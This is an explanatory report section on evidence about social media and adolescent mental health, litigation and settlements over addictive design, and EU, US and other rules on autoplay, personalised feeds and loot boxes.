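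*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) uses Facebook's gradual expansion across American colleges from 2004. Whole campuses got access at once, so the study avoids the problem of measuring what happens when one person quits while their friends stay. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, compared with colleges that didn't have it yet. There were signs that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

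That expansion took place before Facebook introduced its News Feed, so an engagement-maximising recommender can't have been responsible. Deactivation trials don't isolate the effect of recommendations, because they also remove friends' messages and photographs. The X experiment isolated the feed's algorithm and found no detectable effect on life satisfaction. Harm from social media therefore can't automatically be attributed to recommenders.

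### The dispute over adolescents

Most of the trials enrolled adults, while the public argument is mainly about teenagers. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in adolescent depression, anxiety and self-harm that began in the early 2010s. He points out that the rise began in several countries around the same time and was worst among girls, who use social media more than boys do. He proposes that phones harm teenagers by replacing time with friends, cutting into sleep, fragmenting attention and causing addiction. He also argues that parents can't solve the problem on their own, because a teenager who is the only one without an account loses touch with everyone else.

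Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist, rejected the book's main causal claim in a 2024 review in *Nature*. She wrote that researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found none, or small and mixed ones. Most of the evidence is correlational, and young people who already have problems may use social media more or differently. Many things changed in the 2010s, so two trends rising together is weak evidence that one caused the other. She worries that attention to phones will distract from other causes of distress and from a shortage of care.

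Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, examined surveys of more than 355,000 adolescents. Researchers can analyse such surveys in thousands of reasonable ways, so Orben and Przybylski looked at the whole range of results from different analyses instead of picking one. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Przybylski had also helped write the letter against gaming disorder.

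Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge replied that this average hides the problem because it combines television and games with social media, and boys with girls. Among girls, for social media alone, they find correlations of up to about 0.2, compared with about 0.06 for the average, which is equivalent to 0.4% of the variation.

Even correlations this small can matter in a large population. Suppose the most distressed 10% of girls have depression, and heavier use raises every girl's distress by the size of the correlation, measured in standard deviations. A shift of 0.06 would increase the share with depression to about 11%, and a shift of 0.2 would increase it to about 14%. Across a whole country, the second increase would be a public health problem. But this calculation assumes that the entire correlation is causal, which Odgers doubts.

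### Following children over time

Cohort studies, which follow the same people for years, can at least show whether screen use or symptoms came first, but their findings conflict. *Reciprocal Relationships between Trajectories of Depressive Symptoms and Screen Media Use* found no substantial evidence of a link over time between adolescents' screen use and their depressive symptoms. *Trajectories of Screen Time across Adolescence* found that adolescents whose chatting and surfing had increased were more anxious at 20 than any other group, even after adjusting for earlier anxiety. But adolescents with moderate screen use were less likely to be anxious than those with low use.

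Type of use and age are two possible reasons for the mixed results. *Excessive Screen Time Among U.S. High School Students* notes that "screen time" includes gaming, chatting, watching videos and reading. Orben and Przybylski, two of the leading sceptics, and their colleagues reported evidence consistent with harm at particular ages in *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022). They found that heavier use predicted slightly lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both sexes at 19.

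In *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health in US Youths* (2025), Xiao, Meng and colleagues followed more than 4,000 American children from about the age of 10. They asked about signs of addictive use, such as being unable to cut down or using an app to forget problems. Nearly a third of the children had addictive-use scores for social media that rose over the years, and these children had roughly twice the risk of suicidal behaviour of those whose scores stayed low. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict suicidal behaviour.

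The result suggests that parents and doctors should ask about distress and loss of control before they count hours of use. It doesn't show that addictive use caused the suicidal behaviour. A child who uses an app to forget her problems may score higher over time because she is getting worse for some other reason. The result also doesn't mean that a third of the children were addicts, because the study grouped them by how their scores changed, not by whether they met a clinical threshold.

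A randomised trial would settle more than another cohort study. Researchers could randomly choose whole schools or friendship groups, persuade them to delay social media for a year, and compare them with others. That would test Haidt's claim about acting together and provide the causal evidence Odgers asks for.

### Facts and words

Haidt accepts a wider range of evidence than his critics do. He thinks that timing, correlations, experiments and young people's own accounts together make a convincing case, and that parents should act before the science is complete. Odgers, Orben and Przybylski put more weight on studies that can separate cause from effect, and on analyses that don't depend on one researcher's choices. Both sides allow that social media may harm some children and not others. The remaining factual questions are how large the causal effect is, for whom, and how much of the rise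 in distress it explains. The evidence supports small average harms among adults and is consistent with larger ones among some adolescents, but it doesn't yet show that social media caused most of the rise.

Whether to call this addiction is partly a question about words. Suppose Alice spends two and a half hours a day on her phone, would prefer to spend 48 minutes less, and does well at work. She is addicted by Allcott and colleagues' definition but healthy by the WHO's, though both would agree on the facts about her. The choice of word still matters because "addiction" may help someone in serious trouble get treatment, while for other users it may only add guilt and make them feel less able to change.

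Part of the dispute over gaming disorder is also factual. Sceptics think excessive gaming is mostly a way of coping, and they are right if treating a patient's depression usually ends the gaming. But if treating the gaming lifts the depression, the separate diagnosis is more useful than they think.

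## What courts and regulators have found about addictive design

Researchers disagree about how much harm social media does, but juries and regulators have had to decide particular cases. Regulators use the term *addictive design* for features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The evidence from these cases has met very different standards.

| Evidence | Standard of proof |
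|---|---|
| Company document or testimony | None by itself; a jury or regulator decides how much weight to give it |
| Jury's finding of negligence | More likely true than not |
| Jury's finding of malice, oppression or fraud | "Clear and convincing evidence", which is a higher standard |
| Judge's refusal to set a verdict aside | Enough evidence for a reasonable jury to have reached it |
| Settlement | None |
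| Preliminary finding by the European Commission | The regulator's provisional view, before the company's formal defence |

### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. She testified that she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and that her addiction to social media had made her mental health problems worse. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*).

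The plaintiff's lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications for harming her. The judge told jurors to ignore the content of what she had watched, because Section 230, a federal law, shields companies from liability for what their users post. The trial therefore didn't test whether a recommender had harmed her by choosing particular kinds of video.

Meta pointed to K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube said it was more like television than social media. According to its data, she had spent an average of about one minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its short-video feed. But the average covers the whole period since Shorts launched in 2020, so it could hide months of heavier use, and it excludes other YouTube videos.

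Only nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies. In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied the companies a new trial (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). She also refused to set the verdict aside, finding "substantial evidence" on causation (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Her ruling means that the jury had enough evidence for its verdict, not that every reasonable jury would have reached it. Meta is appealing.

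### What the jury decided about causation

Jurors used the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) to decide whether Meta was negligent in the "design or operation" of Instagram, and whether that negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing harm to K.G.M. In California, a substantial factor must be more than trivial but doesn't have to be the only cause. The jurors could therefore have accepted everything Meta said about her home life and still found that Meta's negligence was a substantial factor.

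The form asked about Instagram as a whole, so the answers don't show which feature harmed her. A jury could reach the same verdict if, for example, notifications kept waking her at night and infinite scroll had no effect on her.

The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. A second *Verdict Form*, on damages, listed only those two companies and required their shares to add up to 100%. It left no share for the plaintiff's family circumstances, or for TikTok and Snap, which had settled with her before the trial, so the 70% figure doesn't mean that Instagram caused 70% of her problems.

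Proving that a product harmed one person is also different from proving that it harms people on average. Suppose that heavier use raises the share of girls with depression from 10% to 14%, the larger of the two effects in the earlier example. Among 1,000 girls, 140 would be depressed, and 40 of them would not have been without the extra use. That is 29%, which is too low on its own to show that social media more likely than not caused a particular girl's depression. Her lawyers would need evidence about her, such as when her symptoms started and whether they eased when she stopped using social media. They could also argue, as K.G.M. did, that social media worsened problems she already had, which the 29% doesn't include.

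One woman may have suffered serious harm even if the average effect is as small as the deactivation trials suggest, and the verdict can't show how many others are like her.

In the same week, a New Mexico jury decided that Meta had broken state law by harming children's mental health and safety. Meta faces $375 million in damages, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The two cases involved different claims under different laws, so the much larger sum isn't evidence of a stronger effect on each child.

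### Company documents and what they can prove

According to Huamani and Ortutay, the Los Angeles jury found that the companies knew their platforms were dangerous, or likely to be, when used by a minor. The question on the verdict form was broader, covering whether Meta knew or *should reasonably have known* this. A company that had never studied the matter could still have lost.

The finding behind the punitive damages comes closer to addressing the companies' state of mind, and it met the higher standard of proof. But the verdict form combined "malice, oppression, or fraud" in a single question, so it doesn't show which the jurors found. They didn't have to decide that anyone at Meta or YouTube set out to addict children.

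Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified to the jury for about eight hours, according to The Lanier Law Firm's *Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube*, a statement from K.G.M.'s lawyers. Such testimony and internal documents can show what a company knew, but they are not necessarily good evidence of what its product does to people. If an internal study found that heavy users slept badly, it would have the same weakness as a published one, because people who can't sleep may pick up their phones.

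The European Commission has also used internal data and documents in its investigations of TikTok and Meta. It says that TikTok disregarded how much time minors spent on the app at night and how often users opened it, and that Meta disregarded information about minors' night-time use. But people could open an app often out of habit, fear of missing out or enjoyment, and late-night use is stronger evidence of lost sleep than of addiction.

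Settlements can keep a company's documents out of public view. Sarah Gardner, a campaigner and longtime critic of Snap, believes the company settled one case this autumn to avoid releasing thousands of documents showing that it knowingly addicted children. Without a trial, the public can't check whether the documents show this.

### Why companies settle

Over 3,000 cases like K.G.M.'s are pending together in California's state courts, and a federal court has combined over 3,000 more. Judges select a few as *bellwethers*, or test cases, to help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, describes how the later ones fell through:

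- In a case due for trial in July, TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled, and the plaintiff then dropped her claim against Meta.
- In a case due for trial in November, all four companies settled with two teenagers, Kadence and Shawna. The terms are confidential.

TikTok also settled with the state of Alabama in September for at least $100 million.

A company may settle a case it expects to win. Suppose it thinks it has a 30% chance of losing $10 million at trial, and the trial would cost it $2 million in legal fees. Going to trial would cost $5 million on average, so it should accept any settlement below that. It might pay more to avoid bad publicity or keep its documents private.

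Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, told Bansal that the companies have decent defences, especially on causation, because it is hard for a plaintiff to show that a specific feature harmed her. He thinks they settle because that argument is subtle to put to a jury and they aren't sympathetic defendants. If he is right, the settlements are better evidence of how the companies expect juries to behave than of what feeds do to teenagers.

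Eric Goldman, another law professor, compares the bellwether trials to statistical sampling, which fails when the parties can opt out, as they can here by settling. The cases that settle probably differ from those that reach a jury, so even many verdicts wouldn't show what share of the remaining claims are sound.

### Meta's settlement with the states

The largest settlement came in August 2026, less than ten days into the trial of a case brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. According to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, $12 billion is guaranteed, and the other $5 billion or so depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under equivalent restrictions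 and comparable financial obligations. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

Meta also has to change Facebook and Instagram for teenagers. It must limit their access and notifications at night, limit their daily use, prompt them to take breaks and hide like counts by default. It must let them switch to a chronological feed that isn't personalised, give parents more controls and ban some filters that imitate cosmetic procedures. Within a year, it must be able to distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy.

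Hiding like counts by default will probably affect many more teenagers than the optional chronological feed, since few people change a default. Chronological feeds reduced use in the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, but the researchers switched participants to those feeds instead of leaving them to opt in.

Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, lists infinite scroll among the problematic features that the settlement doesn't address. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law, says the settlement relies too much on parents and too little on changing default algorithms designed to keep children on the platforms.

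A daily limit restricts how long infinite scroll can keep teenagers on the app, if they can't easily get around it. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a time limit can also lead platforms to make their services less addictive. But within the limit, Meta's recommender can still choose whatever keeps a teenager watching.

If its rivals accept similar rules, Meta must pay more, extend the night-time block and tighten the daily limit. A teenager who reaches her limit on Instagram can open TikTok, so Meta loses less from a strict limit if TikTok has one too. Ichihashi and Kim found that, for a similar reason, competing platforms may gain from a common cap on addictiveness.

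An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. The audits could produce much better evidence than the settlement itself, such as on whether night-time limits reduce total use or only move it to the afternoon, but outside researchers may never see that evidence.

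### The European Commission's findings

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. The Commission can therefore find a company in breach for assessing a risk badly, without proving that the design made any particular person ill.

The European Commission announced its first findings on addictive design in February 2026. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it argued that TikTok constantly rewards users with new content, which feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode". In July it made much the same case against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). Its November findings, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s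 ‘For You’ feed in breach*, concern "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them.

| Case | Features at issue | Changes the Commission suggests |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, February | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, highly personalised recommendations | Disable infinite scroll over time; add effective screen-time breaks, including at night; adapt the recommender |
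| Facebook and Instagram, July | The same four | Turn off infinite scroll and autoplay by default; add effective breaks; make the recommender less engagement-oriented |
| TikTok, November | Recommendations based on viewing time and likes | Stop using viewing time as a signal; rely more on stated preferences; make controls easier to use; test the algorithm regularly |

The Commission also rejects the companies' existing safeguards. It says that users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and that parental controls demand time and skill from parents. The objection to the screen-time tools fits Allcott and colleagues' experiment, which reduced use with limits that people mostly couldn't immediately override. The evidence for "autopilot" is less direct, because the Netflix autoplay experiment is consistent with the idea but didn't measure self-control.

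TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" (Daher, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*, 2026). Meta has the right to examine the Commission's files and reply in writing.

### Rabbit holes and viewing time

The November case most directly addresses the difference between what people watch and what they say they want. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission found that TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something.

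Suppose a feed gives a video one point for each second it predicts Alice will watch, and subtracts five points if she has marked similar videos "not interested". Alice has marked videos about extreme dieting this way. A new dieting video with a predicted watch time of 30 seconds gets 25 points, and a cookery video with a predicted watch time of 20 seconds gets 20, so the feed shows her the dieting video despite her feedback.

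If TikTok stopped using viewing time, her request would count for more. But few people use such buttons, so the feed would have less information about everyone else. The loop could also continue through likes, which the Commission names as part of the problem.

Alice's taste doesn't have to change for any of this to happen. Her feed could fill with dieting videos because they have always held her attention. The Commission says that repeated exposure may harm health by deepening sadness, anxiety or body dissatisfaction and worsening eating disorders.

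Amnesty International found that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. The opinion piece *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) describes this work as "our research". The research is evidence of how quickly the feed adapts, but it doesn't measure how often this happens to real children or whether they come to want such videos.

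TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. A fairly simple experiment could test the claim about control. TikTok could pick users who mark a video "not interested", ignore the request for a random half of them, and compare how many similar videos each half sees over the next week. If the difference is small, the button doesn't give users much control.

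### Will the findings survive in court?

None of the three findings is a final decision. If the Commission confirms one, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and the company can challenge the decision in court.

In *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Julian Morgan thinks the Commission could lose. A public authority may punish a company only for breaking a rule clear enough that the company could have known what it required. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with risks to mental wellbeing, but it doesn't define addictive design or mention infinite scroll or autoplay. The Commission can issue guidelines on particular risks but hasn't done so for addictive design.

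This is a serious objection to a fine, but it has little bearing on whether the features are harmful. Morgan himself thinks the evidence on compulsive use is substantial and action is overdue. The lack of a rule against autoplay also matters less to the Commission's complaint that TikTok ignored night-time use by minors, because the Act expressly requires platforms to assess risks to wellbeing.

In an earlier case against X, the Commission took about 17 months from preliminary findings to a final decision. At the same pace, it would decide the first TikTok case in mid-2027, the Meta case at the end of 2027 and the rabbit-hole case in spring 2028, and appeals would add years. Morgan expects negotiation instead, since a company can offer binding commitments to redesign its service. Such a deal could change what millions of people see long before a court would rule on the Commission's evidence,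 and could prevent such a ruling altogether.

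## Rules on autoplay, infinite scroll and loot boxes

The European Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta are based on a law that doesn't mention autoplay or infinite scroll. In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed two laws that cover both features: the EU KIDS Act on 17 September and the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes them as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on both proposals and may change them.

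The KIDS Act would broadly ban, for minors, the features that the Digital Fairness Act would let adults switch off. California and New York have focused on personalised feeds for minors.

| Mechanism | Digital Fairness Act | EU KIDS Act (minors only) | California and New York (minors only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous play | Off switch | Ban, unless there are effective breaks | – |
| Notifications | Off switch for those unrelated to the user's own activity | Ban on some that draw minors back; push notifications off by default | Parental consent for notifications at night |
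| Rewards at set intervals | Off switch | Ban on rewards for repeated engagement | – |
| Paid random rewards | Published odds and an off switch; ban for minors | Ban on social networks and video platforms | – |
| Simulated relationships | Off switch | Ban on designs that may create emotional dependency | – |
| Personalised ranking | No general rule | Option without profiling; engagement signals off by default | Parental consent |

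### What adults could switch off

The draft Digital Fairness Act would require an off switch in any digital product whose design is intended to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or can reasonably be foreseen to do so. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), people must be able to disable the features one by one or all together, using accessible and effective controls.

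The word "foreseen" matters for recommenders because software that searches for the most engaging policy can find a harmful one that no engineer intended. A company's own experiments may then be the deciding evidence, according to a commentary in National Law Review, because a company that tested a feature and refined it to increase time spent will struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the effect.

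But more time isn't necessarily compulsive or excessive use, and the proposal defines neither term. In the Netflix experiment, autoplay added about 21 minutes of viewing a day, but a regulator would still have to decide whether those minutes were excessive. It could ask people beforehand how long they want to watch, then check whether autoplay makes them watch longer than that.

Once the rule applies, enforcement should be easier than under current consumer law. A breach would count as unfair in itself, so an authority wouldn't have to show that the feature was likely to distort the average consumer's decisions. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the proposal also bans attempts to undermine these rules through interface design. A company that placed the switch six menus deep would risk breaching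 both that ban and the requirement for an accessible control.

In the largest cases, a companion law would let the Commission fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026), the practice must harm consumers in at least two thirds of member states (18 of the 27), and those states must contain at least two thirds of the EU's population. Small and medium-sized companies are exempt from these fines. When national authorities handle a cross-border case, each state's maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

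Courts and authorities could also order companies to disclose evidence about how their interfaces work and what effects they have. If internal experiments become public this way, researchers could learn a lot about the size of those effects.

The Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes this period as short for a law that requires so many companies to redesign their interfaces.

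### What the KIDS Act would ban for minors

The KIDS Act would prohibit social media and video platforms from using designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Examples in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) include endless feeds without meaningful breaks, rewards for posting or livestreaming, and mechanisms that take benefits away from users who don't return regularly. The protections would apply unless the provider has established that the user is over 18.

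The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the Digital Services Act already recommended that platforms disable features by default for minors if those features can contribute to excessive use. The KIDS Act would make part of that advice binding.

The EU KIDS Act would also limit access by age. On social networks and video platforms with risky functions, children under 13 couldn't have accounts, and 13- and 14-year-olds could use only a limited account that a parent sets up, for at most an hour a day. From 15, teenagers could open their own accounts but would keep the design protections until 18. According to National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*, platforms would also have to protect school time and core sleeping hours.

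The rules on recommenders go further than anything in the Digital Fairness Act. Platforms would have to offer minors a feed without profiling and turn *engagement-based signals* off by default. If these signals include viewing time and clicks, a platform couldn't use how long a 16-year-old watches dieting videos to choose what to show her next, unless someone changed the setting. The rule's effect depends on who may change that setting and how easily.

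The requirement for "effective" breaks will also need testing. Late-night use rose after the sleep reminders described earlier in the report, so showing people a break doesn't guarantee that they will watch less.

### How the two laws divide the field

Which law applies depends on both the user's age and the kind of service. Suppose Alice has a 16-year-old brother, Tom, who uses three apps that reward him for coming back every day:

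- On a video platform, the KIDS Act would govern both the daily rewards and any paid random rewards.
- In an online game, the KIDS Act would govern the daily rewards, but the Digital Fairness Act's ban on selling random rewards to minors would apply.
- On a fitness tracker outside the scope of the KIDS Act, only the Digital Fairness Act would apply, so Tom's daily rewards could stay on until he switched them off.

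Alice would have the same right to an off switch on all three. The rules leave a gap in the protection of minors on the fitness tracker, where a streak could put the same pressure on Tom as it does on the video platform.

Several authorities would enforce the Digital Fairness Act. Those responsible for the Digital Services Act would handle the rules on addictive design for online platforms, and KIDS Act authorities would handle the rules on minors for services that the KIDS Act covers. According to the commentary in National Law Review, a social network could face three separate tracks of supervision for closely related conduct. This may burden companies, and users may send complaints to the wrong office.

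### An off switch or a safe default?

The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that this was the wrong choice. She advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), a campaign group that had asked for features to be off by default if they encourage people to spend time or money. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal tedious and people's irritation then became an argument against the privacy rules.

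Several members of the European Parliament agree with her. The Brussels Times quotes Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian social democrat, who said the Commission was leaving all the responsibility with users while the apps' design undermined their choices. Van Brempt's group wants addictive features to start only after users explicitly consent. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, replied that many consumers want these features and that adults should have "choice and transparency".

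Some people want these features, as Virkkunen says. Some Netflix viewers, for instance, use autoplay to fall asleep. But they could still switch it on if it were off by default, so their preference doesn't show which default is better.

Suppose 60 of 100 adults prefer autoplay off and 40 prefer it on. If it starts on and two of the 60 find the switch, 58 people have a setting they don't want, compared with five if it starts off and 35 of the 40 switch it on. The safe default, off, could leave fewer people with an unwanted setting even if 60 preferred autoplay on and 40 preferred it off. Starting with it on would leave 38 such people if two of the 40 found the switch, while starting with it off would leave eight if 52 of the 60 switched it on.

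These numbers are based on the assumption that people switch autoplay on more readily than off. That is plausible because the company decides how visible the switch is, and it gains from more viewing. Meta saw a similar pattern with like counts, where far more people changed the setting when the counts were hidden by default than when they were visible. But the design may have nudged them, so this doesn't show that all of them had thought about it and wanted to see the counts.

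Turning autoplay off by default would give companies a reason to pester people until they turned it on. The Digital Fairness Act would ban repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, but someone who has never touched a setting hasn't clearly made one. Lawmakers who want safe defaults would therefore need to limit how often a company may ask people to change them.

Public opinion offers some support for safe defaults. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who backed EU action on addictive design preferred such features to be opt-in. The figure excludes people who opposed EU action, and respondents to a consultation on consumer law are unlikely to be typical of the public.

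The social democrats also want people to have to opt in to personalised recommendations. The case for this is weaker than the case for switching autoplay off by default, because personalisation helps people find things they like, while autoplay only saves them a tap. Facebook and Instagram users also saw more untrustworthy content after researchers moved them to chronological feeds.

Neither default would help Alice much at one in the morning if she could turn autoplay back on instantly. The time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment worked partly because changes took effect the next day. A similar delay would let her make the choice on reflection.

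### Do existing laws already cover this?

Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing EU law already addresses these harms. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* grants that this argument has "surface appeal", because the Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and consumer law bans misleading practices.

However, that ban applies only to online platforms, and a game or a streaming service may not count as one. It also leaves out practices that consumer law covers. The companies' case is stronger for the biggest social networks, which already have to assess and reduce risks to users' wellbeing. Even for those networks, the new law would partly address Julian Morgan's objection about unclear rules, because it lists features that companies have to change.

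Even with the list, the law is partly vague, because companies still have to judge when use is compulsive or excessive. This vagueness is less worrying when the law requires an off switch than when it imposes a ban. A cautious company could add switches to all its listed features and lose only the viewing of people who turn those features off. Under the KIDS Act, by contrast, a company that guesses wrong about what is "likely to encourage" excessive use could have designed an illegal product.

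Domínguez de Olazábal raises the opposite problem, that companies might use the off switch as a defence. The Digital Fairness Act also bans manipulative interfaces generally and treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Some autoplay designs could therefore be unlawful even with an off switch, and she wants the law to make clear how the switch relates to the ban.

The Commission estimates that its measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Any reduction in harm from the off switch depends heavily on how many people use it.

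### Personalised feeds and free speech in the United States

California's SB 976, which became law in 2024, bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Broadly, this means a feed that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or their device, such as what they watched before. Minors can still search for videos and see posts from accounts they follow. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, from the same year, has a similar rule. Both laws also require parental consent for notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m., and California's restricts them during school hours.

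NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the Californian law on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. It argued that choosing and arranging posts is expression, like editing a newspaper. The Supreme Court had partly accepted this reasoning in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where it treated feeds that apply a platform's own content standards as expressive. But it left open whether feeds that respond only to what users do are also expressive.

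That distinction matters for a recommender that maximises engagement, because if it shows Tom whatever will keep him watching, it isn't obvious what message the company is expressing. The company could reply that it also ranks clickbait and abusive posts lower, which does reflect editorial judgement. Real feeds do both, so a court would have to look at how each feed works.

In September 2025, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit largely refused to block California's SB 976, though it did block a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. It held that NetChoice hadn't shown that the feed rules were unconstitutional in general, and that whether a particular feed is expressive depends on facts about each company. So the ruling didn't decide whether California may restrict a specific feed, such as YouTube's. Meta, Google and TikTok brought their own challenges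 that November.

New York's law can't take effect until 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the detailed rules, which her office proposed in September 2025.

Minors may also have their own right to receive speech, and a feed restriction makes some of that speech harder to find. The states can answer that the posts remain available and that a parent can consent to the personalised feed. That answer is weaker for a teenager who relies on recommendations to find a community his parents disapprove of.

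### Loot boxes

The Digital Fairness Act would require sellers of loot boxes, which are paid random rewards, to publish their possible contents and the odds of getting each item. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), players of any age could disable loot boxes, and companies couldn't offer them to under-18s. Items priced in a game's own currency would also need a price in real money. Minors couldn't buy "pay-to-win" items, which are items needed to succeed or progress in a game.

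The ban for minors would apply if a product targets them or the seller knows "with reasonable certainty" that they use it. An age rating that marks a game as suitable for under-18s could be evidence of this. But the proposal doesn't require age checks, and it says sellers shouldn't have to collect extra personal data. A seller could therefore be deemed to know that children play its game without being able to tell which players are children. The commentary in National Law Review suggests that one design that is safe for everyone may be the only workable option for some services.

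Published odds may help players less than they seem to. Suppose one box in 50 holds the item a player wants, and each box costs €2. The chance of still not having the item after 50 boxes is 0.98^50, or about 36%, though a player who reads "2%" might expect to have it by then. One player in ten would still be without it after 114 boxes, which cost €228. Stating those amounts would be more informative than stating the 2%, but the box would still give rewards on a variable-ratio schedule.

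China has required games to publish loot-box odds since 2017. Leon Xiao and colleagues examined 91 of the country's highest-grossing iPhone games that sold loot boxes. About 96% complied by publishing the odds somewhere, but only 5.5% displayed them automatically on the purchase screen.

Belgium's gambling regulator declared in 2018 that paid loot boxes broke existing gambling law. Some large companies withdrew games or removed loot boxes, but when Xiao later checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium, 82 still sold random rewards. This is strong evidence that a ban without enforcement does little, though it doesn't show how much Belgian players would have spent without the ban.

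The Dutch gambling regulator fined the games company EA €10 million over player packs in its FIFA football games. The country's highest administrative court overturned the fine in 2022 because it considered the packs part of a larger game of skill, not a separate game of chance. A law aimed specifically at paid random rewards would not depend on that distinction.

A 2025 Brazilian child-protection law, in force since March 2026, bans loot boxes in games that are aimed at minors or that minors are likely to play. Australia's milder rule, in force since September 2024, requires new games with paid random items to be rated at least M, which means "not recommended for under 15". The rating is only advice, so a 12-year-old can still buy the game and the boxes.

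The EU proposals would give companies more reason to comply than the Belgian ban does, because they include large fines and central enforcement. But a regulator would still have to check thousands of games, many of which change their rewards every few weeks.

### What an engagement-maximising recommender could still do

Each of these rules removes an action available to the recommender or the company that runs it. If the objective stays the same, the system will search for the most engaging action that remains.

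| Rule | Action it removes | Route it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch for autoplay | Starting the next item without a tap, for people who use the switch | Choosing a more tempting thumbnail |
| Breaks for minors | Showing an endless feed without a pause | Placing a cliffhanger just before the break |
| Off switch for unrelated notifications | Prompting Alice about things she had no part in | Showing her posts to friends who are likely to reply, which produces notifications about her own activity |
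| Off switch for rewards at set intervals | Offering a daily streak | Letting likes and replies reward frequent visits |
| Ban on paid random rewards for minors | Selling Tom a random item | Giving him free random items for longer play, unless another rule prevents it |
| Limits on simulated relationships | Having a chatbot act hurt when he leaves | Promising him one more piece of information |
| Limits on engagement signals and personalised feeds for minors | Learning from his individual viewing | Comparing whole feed designs and keeping the one that holds minors longest |

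Some of these routes are less effective than the ones they replace. For example, a thumbnail only works if Alice chooses to click it, while autoplay continues unless she is annoyed enough to stop it. Other routes may work just as well. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a message promising one more thing kept people chatting longer than any message that simulated a needy companion.

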